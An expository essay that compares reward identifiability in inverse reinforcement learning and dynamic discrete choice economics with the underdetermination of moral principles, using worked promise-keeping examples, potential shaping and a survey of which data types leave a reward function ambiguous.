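# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and the underdetermination of moral principles

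## Rewards, choices and moral principles

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In economics, the estimation of dynamic discrete choice models has much the same purpose and mathematics. In both fields, different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even a complete record of the behaviour leaves the goal partly undetermined. Moral philosophers face a similar problem. They look for the principles behind people's judgments of particular cases (this lie was wrong, that one was allowed), and incompatible principles sometimes fit those judgments equally well. Few authors have compared the two problems. How much the results about rewards imply for moral principles depends on how similar the problems are, and judging that requires the definitions on both sides.

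### States, actions and rewards

Researchers in both fields model repeated choice as a Markov decision process. A state is a description of the chooser's circumstances, and an action is something the chooser can do in that state. The environment consists of the states, the available actions and the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

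A reward function gives a number, r(s, a), to each action a in each state s, and the chooser in the model tries to accumulate as much of this reward as possible. The word does not imply payment or pleasure. The number can stand for anything the chooser cares about, including keeping faith with a friend. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards with each step into the future: at γ = 0.9 a reward of 5 counts as 4.5 if it is one step away and as 4.05 if it is two. A policy is the rule, or the set of probabilities, by which a chooser picks actions in each state. Its value is the expected discounted reward, that is, the average over everything chance may bring of

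r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each action also has a value, Q(s, a), which is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, assuming the chooser acts as well as possible from then on.

Suppose a borrower has promised to return a bicycle today and can return it or keep it. Keeping it earns a reward of 3. Returning it earns nothing immediately, but the owner will then lend the bicycle again, which gives the borrower a reward of 5 at the next step, after which the episode ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, returning the bicycle has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than the 3 from keeping it. With γ = 0.5, the value of returning it falls to 2.5, so a borrower who maximizes discounted reward keeps the bicycle.

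Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this arguably adds nothing within one environment, because averaging over the possible next states gives a single number per action. But that average changes when the probabilities of the next states change, so the fuller form is needed for any argument about new environments.

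### Working backwards from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, such as 1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw, and the machine learns by trial and error a policy for collecting the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows what reward function to supply. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from an observed policy. The observer usually knows or estimates the environment and the discount factor. Rudolf Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether observing a controller's optimal policy could reveal the costs it minimises, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement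 learning* (2021).

Inverse reinforcement learning has worked at large scale. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Such improvements do not require finding the true reward function. Skalse and Abate observe that an engineer who wants a machine to imitate an expert can accept any inferred preferences that help it do so, whereas someone who wants to understand an agent's motives needs the real ones. A search for the principles behind a person's moral judgments aims at understanding, so it must find the principles that person actually holds.

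To infer rewards from choices, the observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces choices. The simplest is perfect optimality, in which the chooser always takes an action with the highest value. Under this model, the borrower with γ = 0.9 returns the bicycle every time, and the observer learns that returning it is worth at least as much as keeping it, but not how much more. Cao and colleagues note the extreme case of a reward function that gives every action the same number, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal.

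People make mistakes, and many researchers therefore prefer Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the chooser takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The positive number β sets how closely choice follows value: near 0 the choices are almost random, and for very large β they approach perfect optimality. Between two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the difference in value). The borrower's values differ by 1.5, so at β = 1 the borrower returns the bicycle on about 82 per cent of occasions and at β = 2 on about 95 per cent. An observer who knows β can read the size of the difference off the frequencies, which perfect optimality would have hidden.

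A closely related model assumes an entropy-regularised chooser, who maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading choices over several actions (entropy measures that spread). The formula keeps its exponential form, but the values in it now include future bonuses. Skalse and Abate motivate this model with a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with connections would be slightly faster, because one missed connection would undo the gain. Economists derive the same choice probabilities from different assumptions. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the chooser is optimal and only looks random because the observer cannot see some of the factors that the chooser takes into account. Identical records of choice can therefore come from a preference for varied actions or from reasons hidden from the observer.

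### Too few observations and non-identifiability

An observer can fail to learn a reward function because she has seen too few choices, or because several reward functions predict the same choices. In the second case, more choices of the same kind will not help. Econometricians have long distinguished these two problems. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) divided inference into two steps, from the observations to their probability distribution and from that distribution to the equations describing behaviour. He called the difficulty of the second step the "identification problem".

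Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, frames identification as a thought experiment about what one could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. In his example, someone who knows nothing of optics or human behaviour sees a person and their reflection in a mirror move together. However many times the observer sees this, they cannot learn from it whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Identification analysis therefore sets an upper bound on what one can learn from finite data, as Manski (2022) writes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*.

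Cao and colleagues separate estimating the policy and the environment from inferring the reward in inverse reinforcement learning. If an observer counts how often the chooser takes each action in each state, the frequencies converge on the true policy, provided every state keeps recurring. Similar counts reveal the environment's transition probabilities. They therefore treat both as exactly known and ask what follows about the reward. Even then, the reward function is at best identifiable up to a class, meaning that unlimited data determine it except for a set of transformations that leave the data unchanged. Theorems describe that set for each behavioural model.

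The bicycle example shows how this happens. Another borrower might gain nothing from future loans but attach a reward of 4.5 to returning the bicycle as promised and 3 to keeping it. Both borrowers then value returning it at 4.5 and keeping it at 3. If they are optimal, both always return it; if they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, both return it 82 per cent of the time. More observations of this choice would not reveal which borrower is prudent and which cares about the promise. Cao and colleagues regard disentangling immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of the field. A change of circumstances could distinguish the two borrowers. If the owner is about to emigrate, returning the bicycle is worth nothing to the prudent borrower but still 4.5 to the other.

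What "unlimited data" includes therefore matters a good deal. The AI forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* asks whether one could in theory learn what humans care about from their behaviour. It grants the learner any number of observations and the power to place people in simulated surroundings with false memories of their lives, which is far more than a longer record of the same situations.

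### Case judgments and moral principles

On the moral side, the data are case judgments, which are verdicts on what someone ought to do, or may do, in a particular situation. They are the natural counterpart of observed choices, but moral philosophers also use other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* emphasises that people hold considered judgments at every level of generality, up to first principles.

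On one common conception, a moral principle is a universal claim that all actions of a certain type are wrong, or right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of promise-breaking. The encyclopedia's entry *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* distinguishes standards, which give the deepest explanation of why actions are right or wrong, from guides, which people follow in daily life. In investing, "buy low and sell high" is like a standard because it explains success on the stock market, but the advice to diversify is a more useful guide. Someone who looks for the principles behind judgments about cases is looking for standards.

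Two principles can easily agree on every case so far. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, considers children whose elders correct them almost only for things they do themselves, such as breaking a promise. The corrections fit the rule "don't break promises", but they also fit "minimise all promise-breaking", since a child's own broken promises count towards the total. The rules conflict when, for instance, breaking one promise would stop two other people from breaking theirs.

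Learners settle on one of these rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants needed only a single example of someone intentionally causing a forbidden outcome to infer the narrower rule, which prohibits causing the outcome but not allowing it. May reports that Nichols explains this statistically. If a friend rolls an unseen die twelve times and gets a number below six every time, the die could have six sides or ten, but such a run is about 460 times likelier with six. Similarly, the longer a child's elders say nothing about other people's promises, the less likely it is that they mean the wider rule.

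This reasoning works only because the hypotheses give the evidence different probabilities. If two principles give the same verdict in every possible case, and the choice of examples favours neither, further cases don't change their relative probability. Baumann examines this harder situation in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*. Moral underdetermination occurs when incompatible moral principles or theories fit the same judgments about cases. He models it on science, where rival theories about the hidden make-up of the world may fit all the available evidence. He sets aside the complaint that case judgments are too few or too vague, and some versions of the underdetermination thesis he discusses cover all possible moral judgments.

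In moral underdetermination, people know the verdicts but cannot settle on the principle. Psychologists use the same word for the reverse problem, in which people know the rules but must guess the verdict on a new case that the rules do not settle. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 40 adults that mice on a farm may visit the red and yellow barns, and these adults rated a visit to the green barn at 1.93 out of 6 for permissibility. Another 40, who read that mice must not visit the red and yellow barns, rated the same visit at 5.74.

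### The comparison

The two problems line up as follows.

| Inverse reinforcement learning | Moral judgment |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Moral principle |
| Policy | Pattern of verdicts |
| Environment | Range of cases |
| Behavioural model | Reliability of the judge |
| Class of transformations that leave choices unchanged | Set of rival principles that fit the same verdicts |

The row on policies is the best supported. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory's verdicts by a "rightness function", which assigns to each situation the options that are permissible in it. They note that this is formally the choice function of decision theory, with "permissible" in place of "chosen". In an example they take from Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest may take the medium or the small slice of cake when a big one is also on the plate, but only the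 small slice when the big one is gone. Even the match between policies and rightness functions is imperfect, because a policy gives the probability of each action, while a rightness function may permit two slices without assigning them probabilities. A policy also describes what someone does, which may not be what that person thinks is right.

The other rows are inferred from the definitions and are looser. A philosopher's case usually states its outcomes and ends there, whereas an environment has probabilities and future rewards to discount. The row on reliability pairs two ways of handling error. In John Rawls's method, according to another encyclopedia article, *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins by dropping moral judgments made in distress, with little confidence, or in other conditions that invite mistakes. An observer with a Boltzmann model keeps the mistakes in the data and assumes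 a rule for how often they occur. Both methods require someone to decide in advance when the judge is likely to be wrong.

There are four competing views on whether each row holds and what follows if it does. Some hold that the remaining ambiguity is harmless because reward functions that fit the same choices also recommend the same conduct. Skalse and Abate confirm this for the standard behavioural models, provided nobody uses the learned reward in a new environment. Others expect more varied situations to remove the ambiguity, and Cao and colleagues prove that an entropy-regularised chooser's policies under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Sceptics answer that choices cannot reveal values at all without assumptions about the chooser, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann supported this position with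 impossibility theorems in 2018. Finally, some philosophers, including Baumann as well as Dietrich and List, hold that a moral theory also explains why acts are right, so someone who had recovered every verdict, or a reward function that reproduces them all, could still be missing the principle.

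## Which reward functions fit the same choices

The four views differ on what the ambiguity implies, but they can all accept the theorems about its extent. A very small environment, in which a promise is either standing or broken, is enough to illustrate these theorems. While the promise stands, the chooser can keep it, which leaves it standing, or break it. Once it is broken, the chooser can do nothing, which leaves it broken, or make amends, which restores it. The discount factor is 0.5.

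### What optimal choices reveal

Kalman's 1964 question concerned quadratic costs, in which the square of each deviation from a target is multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Cao and colleagues credit Kalman with observing that an optimal policy reveals very little, since the observed actions have the highest value but other actions may have the same value. They also cite Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) for the point that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one solution.

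Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

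Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the discounted reward of following the policy from each state. The inequality therefore requires that taking action a once and then returning to the policy is never better than following the policy throughout.

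Suppose an optimal chooser always keeps a promise and, if it is broken, always makes amends. Let a standing promise have reward x and a broken one reward y. Following this policy is worth 2x from the standing state (x + 0.5x + 0.25x and so on) and y + x from the broken state. The policy is optimal exactly when 2x ≥ y + x, which simplifies to x ≥ y. However long an observer watches this chooser, they can learn only that a standing promise is worth at least as much as a broken one.

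The case x = y, the constant reward, always satisfies the condition. Amin and Singh show that this reward remains consistent with the agent's behaviour after any number of further experiments in any number of environments, because an indifferent agent may behave in any way. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some agents with real preferences. Amin and Singh treat two other ambiguities as matters of notation. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment, so the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 describe the same incentives in different units.

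If rewards can also depend on actions, the observer has even more freedom. Cao and colleagues mention giving a positive reward to whatever the chooser did in each state and zero to everything else. This fits any behaviour, provided the positive reward is the same in every state. If the reward were much larger in one state, the chooser might do better by departing from the observed behaviour to get there. The moral equivalent would be the principle "do whatever this person would do", which fits all of that person's conduct without explaining it.

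Judgments about cases can rule out more reward functions than conduct does. Keeping a promise is compatible with a constant reward, under which keeping and breaking the promise are equally good. Judging that it would be wrong to break the promise rules out that reward. This follows from the definitions if "permissible" means "has the highest value", but none of these papers draws the inference.

### Potential shaping

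A larger and less obvious source of ambiguity emerged from a practical problem. Programmers often add bonuses to a reward function to help a machine learn faster, but a careless bonus can change what it learns. Suppose keeping the promise earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The best policy is to keep the promise forever, which has a value of 2. If the programmer adds a bonus of 4 for making amends, the best policy is to break the promise and make amends repeatedly, which has a value of about 2.67.

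Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function are safe. Besides the familiar change of units, they found one family. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the chooser enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. With discounting over the whole history, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels with the negative term in the next step, and discounting shrinks the last positive term towards zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The total reward of every policy that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and whichever policy was best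 is still best. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

The same paper contains the converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look optimal. This condition matters because an observer often knows the environment. Cao and colleagues point out that potential shaping does not cover all the reward functions that fit an optimal policy in one known environment. For example, the constant reward fits the policy of keeping promises and making amends, but no potential turns it into a reward of 1 for keeping a promise and 0 for everything else.

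### Two choosers who behave alike

Ruth's reward is 1 whenever she keeps the promise and 0 for everything else. Owen's rewards are Ruth's, adjusted by giving the broken state a potential of 4 and the standing state a potential of 0. He therefore gets 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 for breaking the promise, 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 for leaving it broken, and 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 for making amends.

| State | Action | Next state | Ruth's reward | Owen's reward | Ruth's action value | Owen's action value |
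|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Keep | Standing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standing | Break | Broken | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Broken | Let it lie | Broken | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Broken | Make amends | Standing | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |

The action values assume that the chooser does as well as possible afterwards. If Ruth breaks the promise, she gets nothing now. Her best course is then to make amends and keep the promise from then on, which is worth 1 in the broken state and 0.5 today after discounting. Owen gets 2 at once, but the broken state is worth −3 to him, or −1.5 today, so breaking the promise is also worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

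Once the promise is broken, every action is worth 4 less to Owen than to Ruth. This doesn't affect his choices, because he compares only the actions open to him in his current state. For both, keeping the promise is worth 1.5 more than breaking it, and making amends is worth 0.5 more than not making them. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they keep a standing promise 82 per cent of the time and make amends for a broken one 62 per cent of the time. An entropy-regularised chooser, whose action values include the bonus for varied behaviour, would keep the promise 79 per cent of the time and make amends 59 per cent of the time with either reward function.

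The percentages rule out some rewards that fitted an optimal chooser. The constant reward, for example, no longer fits, because an indifferent person would break half of all standing promises. But no amount of this data will distinguish Ruth from Owen.

### One free number for each state

Do noisy choices leave any ambiguity apart from potential shaping? For an entropy-regularised chooser in a known environment with a known discount factor, Cao and colleagues proved that they do not. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and let v be any function at all that gives a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the policy π and makes v(s) the value of being in each state s:

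r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The sum is over the possible next states s′, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and λ, which corresponds to 1/β, is the weight of the bonus for varied behaviour. The last two terms are potential shaping with the sign reversed, averaged over next states.

The proof starts from the fact that, in this model, λ log π(a | s) equals the value of the action minus the value of the state. The value of the action is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so solving for the reward gives the formula. It remains to show that a chooser with this reward assigns the value v(s) to each state s. Suppose the true values differ from v by g(s). At the state where g is smallest, the equations require g to be at least γ times a weighted average of g over later states, and that average cannot be below the smallest g.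 Since γ is less than 1, the smallest g cannot be negative. A similar argument at the state where g is largest shows that the largest g cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities of the k actions must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The promise example has four rewards and two observed frequencies, which leaves two free numbers. One raises or lowers all the rewards together, and the other sets how much better or worse it is to have a broken promise than a standing one.

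The simpler Boltzmann-rational chooser leaves the same gap. An observer who knows β can infer from the odds between actions only the differences in action value within each state. Any other reward function that fits must therefore shift the action values by the same amount for every action in a given state, and that amount is the negative of a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists the classes of reward functions that fit other kinds of data equally well.

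If the observer does not know β, the reward's units are uncertain too. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the data cannot separate the scale of the reward from the randomness of the chooser, and follow the usual practice of fixing the randomness at 1. A person who cares twice as much about promises as Ruth does, but whose choices follow value half as closely, would behave exactly like her.

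Since v can be any function, we can set it to zero, which reduces the formula to r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s). The logarithm of the observed policy is therefore a valid reward function. For the entropy-regularised chooser with λ = 1, this gives −0.23 for keeping the promise, −1.58 for breaking it, −0.88 for letting it lie and −0.53 for making amends. Every state has a value of zero, so a chooser with these rewards has no reason to look ahead. Van der Laan and colleagues use this reward function as a stand-in for the true one. Shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same under both reward functions, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

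The log-policy is a convenient stand-in for the reward, but it contains only information already in the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning searches among the log-policies of some class, it solves the same problem as fitting a policy from that class directly to the data. The paper also extends the identifiability results to infinite sets of states and actions. Some popular methods make a similar choice of reward implicitly. According to Cao and colleagues, the usual formulation of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that every state has equal value, and therefore that the chooser is short-sighted.

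### The same result in economics

Economists had reached the same conclusion much earlier. John Rust showed in 1994 that choice data do not in general identify dynamic discrete choice models, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out the degree of underidentification. In their model, a person chooses one of K options in each of two periods, influenced by temporary shocks that the economist cannot observe. If the economist fixes the discount factor, the probability distribution of the shocks, and how much the person values one reference option now and in the future, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining options fits the data. Different assumptions about these yield another set that fits equally well.

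This ambiguity is wider than the one Cao and colleagues describe, because Magnac and Thesmar do not take the discount factor or the form of the randomness as known. They cite Manski's proof that any model of a forward-looking chooser has an equivalent in which the chooser ignores the future. In the promise example, someone with a discount factor of 0 whose immediate rewards equal Ruth's action values (2 for keeping, 0.5 for breaking, 0.5 for letting it lie and 1 for making amends) would choose just as Ruth and Owen do.

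An observer can still recover part of what the chooser wants without assuming anything about the reference option. Given the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, the observer can calculate from the data how much better or worse it is to take some option today and the reference option tomorrow than to take the reference option on both days. But the observer cannot tell from the data how much of that difference comes from each day.

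The economists' model predicts the same choices as the entropy-regularised model when its shocks are suitably distributed, so one theorem covers both. As Kang (2026) states it in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, the theorem is that two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states.

### Conventions that select one reward function

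Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance. In Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, this anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model includes its cost from the start. The observer can then work out the value of every state from how often the chooser takes the anchor action, and then all the other rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method so that it requires fixing only the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

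Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation and does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is correct for behaviour in the given environment, but what the result implies about someone's motives depends heavily on the anchor. If the observer sets the rewards for breaking a promise and for letting it lie to 0, the choices of Ruth and Owen yield Ruth's reward function, in which keeping a promise has a positive reward. If the observer instead sets the rewards for keeping a promise and for making amends to 0, the same choices yield −1.5 for breaking the promise and −0.5 for letting it lie, so wrongdoing is penalised but doing right earns nothing.

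Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward function, for instance by assuming that it depends only on the state. Kang gives the condition under which this identifies the reward up to an added constant, and the promise environment meets it. But no reward of this form fits Ruth and Owen's choices. If the reward depended only on the state, the advantage of ending up with a standing promise would be the same from any starting state, whereas their choices imply an advantage of 1.5 from the standing state and 0.5 from the broken one. Unlike an anchor, such an assumption can therefore conflict with the data.

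### Acts and their aftermath

The theorems are about rewards, and applying them to morality is an inference. Potential shaping moves value between an act and its aftermath, and an observer cannot tell from the choices where the value lies. When Ruth breaks a promise, she loses only the good of keeping it. Owen would rather break a promise than keep it if he could ignore what follows, but he finds a broken promise hard to live with and hard to repair. A third person is short-sighted and responds to the acts alone. All three behave identically in this environment, but a moral philosopher would describe them very differently, and might say that only one of them thinks there is something good about keeping one's word.

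Owen's rewards give breaking a promise twice the credit of keeping it, which may well be a good reason to prefer Ruth's. But that reason rests on a prior opinion about which moral principles are plausible, and that opinion does not come from the verdicts on what to do in the two states.

Philosophers' cases often describe one decision, state the outcomes and stop, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0. The term for the next state then disappears from the shaping formula, and the only remaining freedom is to add the same number to every option in a given case. Magnac and Thesmar make the equivalent point about static choice, where the data identify only differences between utilities. The reward function is then much less ambiguous, but the remaining ambiguity has some moral interest. If a judge says that one should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five,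 the verdict ranks the two options but leaves open whether diverting the trolley is a good act or merely the less terrible of two wrongs.

The missing numbers are all comparisons between states, which choices in a single environment cannot reveal. Cao and colleagues show that the policy and the value of each state together determine the reward. So a judge who could say how much worse it is to have broken a promise than to have one still standing would provide the information missing from Ruth and Owen's choices. People make comparisons like this ("I wish I had never promised"), but seldom in numbers.

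## The view that the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Ruth and Owen have different reward functions but make the same choices. An observer can use either function to correctly predict those choices or find the best policy for either person. On the view that the ambiguity is harmless, this holds generally, so an observer should find the class of reward functions that fit the data but need not look for the true one, because they differ only in ways that affect nobody's decisions.

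### Equivalence in every task

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this view precise. They consider a person who performs many tasks, each with its own known reward, and who has the same intrinsic reward function in all of them. In their example of a working day, the tasks include getting coffee and driving to work, and the intrinsic goals include health, financial well-being and "not violating moral and legal principles". Morality is therefore part of what the learner has to infer, although they mention it only in passing.

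Two intrinsic reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task, whatever the environment and the task's own reward. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the two functions differ by a constant. One direction is familiar, since adding a constant never changes which policies are best.

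For the converse, suppose the difference between two functions θ and θ′ varies from state to state. In a task whose own reward cancels θ′, a person with θ′ is indifferent between all policies, but a person with θ still finds some state j better than some other state i. If both start in i and can either stay there or move to j for good, staying is a mistake for the person with θ but not for the person with θ′.

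For example, suppose one person thinks a standing promise is worth 1 more per step than a broken one, and another thinks it is worth 2 more. Both keep their promises when nothing else is at stake. If a task gives a reward of 1.5 per step for leaving a promise broken, the first person will leave it broken and the second will keep it. In Amin and Singh's earlier paper, doubling a reward function only changed its units, but here the task rewards have known units, so doubling the intrinsic reward changes what the person will do.

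Amin and colleagues call whatever ambiguity remains within an equivalence class "merely representational and of no real consequence". It is hard to disagree, since no decision could depend on the constant. But an observer can narrow the candidates this far only by learning what the person would do in a wide range of tasks, because a single task leaves a much larger class.

Even then, the learner may not need to know more. If the same task keeps recurring, a learner that has seen the person do it once can copy them. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, with the person correcting the learner whenever its policy is noticeably worse than their own. With their algorithm, the number of corrections grows at most roughly with the square of the number of states, however long the sequence of tasks. This guarantee does not require the learner to find the person's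 reward function.

### Matching the data to the use

Most observers have one purpose in mind, so they don't need a reward function that is equivalent to the true one in every task. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity a given purpose allows. The data suffice for a purpose, such as computing the best policy, if any two reward functions that no amount of that data could distinguish would give the same result for that purpose.

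Let f(R) be the data that a chooser with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be the result of putting R to a given use. The data suffice for that use when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The ambiguity tolerance of the use is the set of changes to R that leave g(R) the same.

Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmless depends on what the reward function is used for. Ruth and Owen make the same choices, so data on their choices can't distinguish their reward functions. This doesn't matter for finding the best policy, which for both is to keep promises and make amends. It does matter for working out how much worse the broken state is than the standing one, because the answer is 1 for Ruth (2 − 1) and 5 for Owen (2 − (−3)).

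In a doctoral thesis, Skalse (2025) applies this test to the standard behavioural models. Data from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised chooser determine the ranking of all policies, and Skalse calls the ambiguity of these models unproblematic. For example, Ruth breaks 18 per cent of her standing promises, but an observer who knows how her lapses arise can still work out that, by her own standards, she would do best never to break one. If the moral analogy holds, an observer could learn a person's standards from conduct that falls short of them.

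Data from an optimal chooser also determine the best policy, but they do not in general determine how the other policies rank. Skalse proves this by counting. In the promise environment, only nine patterns of optimal action are possible, because in each of the two states either action may be best or the two may tie. The policies can be ranked in infinitely many ways, so many rankings must share a pattern.

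Suppose Ines has the same rewards as Ruth, except that leaving a promise broken lowers her reward by 10 each time. The best policy for both women is to keep promises and make amends, so they behave identically if they act optimally. But they disagree about two flawed friends. The first always keeps a standing promise but never repairs a broken one, and the second always breaks promises and always makes amends. If the promise is equally likely to be standing or broken at the start, the first friend's policy is worth 1 by Ruth's rewards and −9 by Ines's, while the second friend's is worth 0 by both. Ruth therefore prefers the first friend and Ines prefers the second. This difference matters whenever the best policy can't be achieved, which is common in machine learning and in life.

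### Outcome redistribution

When actions have uncertain results, potential shaping is not the only change to the reward that leaves choices the same. Suppose Ruth can apologise to a friend who accepts half of all apologies. Her average reward for apologising is 1 if she gets 1 whatever the friend does, if she gets 2 for an accepted apology and 0 for a rejected one, or if she gets −3 for an accepted apology and 5 for a rejected one. The possible rewards affect an action's value only through their average, so Ruth would make the same choices in all three cases.

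Changing the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their expected value is called outcome redistribution (S′-redistribution in the papers). Formally, R₂ is an outcome redistribution of R₁ if, for every state s and action a,

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′),

where both sums run over the next states s′. Outcomes with zero probability do not contribute to the sums, so their rewards can take any value at all. If a reward function depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.

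A moral reading of the example is a natural inference. Someone with the first reward function thinks apologising is good, someone with the second thinks being reconciled is good, and someone with the third hopes for rejection. The third function fits Ruth's choices as well as the others do, though most people would dismiss it as perverse.

Better analysis of the choices cannot remove this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that anything computed from an intermediate quantity inherits all of that quantity's ambiguity. Action values don't determine how reward is distributed among an action's possible outcomes, so no policy computed from them does either.

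### What each kind of data leaves open

Besides watching choices, an observer can show someone two histories, which are sequences of states and actions, and ask which is better. A whole history begins in a starting state and never ends, whereas a fragment is a finite piece of a history and may begin in any state. The table lists what Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved about unlimited data of each type. The moral counterparts are inferences from the definitions, since the paper does not discuss morality.

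| Data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Moral counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Yes | Verdicts on which options are right |
| Boltzmann-rational policies | Potential shaping and outcome redistribution | Yes | The conduct of someone who usually does what they think best |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of steps that cannot occur | Yes | Repeated, fallible judgments of which of two episodes was better |
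| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of steps that no history reaches | Yes | The same judgments about complete stories |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The units and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always | An unerring ranking of episodes |
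| Noiseless comparisons of whole histories | At least the units and everything that noisy comparisons of whole histories leave open | Not always | An unerring ranking of complete stories |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | The units and everything that noisy comparisons of whole histories leave open | Yes | Verdicts on risky options |

The first row assumes that a chooser with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. A chooser with a constant reward would then sometimes take every action, so this assumption excludes the constant reward, which fitted every optimal policy in the previous section.

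Comparisons of fragments narrow down the reward much more than choices do, because they separate an act from what follows it. An observer could ask Ruth and Owen to compare the single step of breaking a promise with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. With β = 1, Ruth would prefer breaking the promise half the time, since its reward for her is 0, and Owen would prefer it 88 per cent of the time. If the observer asked only about whole histories that begin with a standing promise, the two would again give the same answers. Shaping changes a history's total reward only by the potential of its starting state, and Owen's potential for a standing promise is 0.

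The row on fragments requires answers to some strange questions. It is not obvious what someone would mean by saying that a broken promise, considered without anything that follows, is better or worse than nothing happening. This makes the row less encouraging for philosophers than it may look, even though they do ask people to evaluate acts apart from their consequences.

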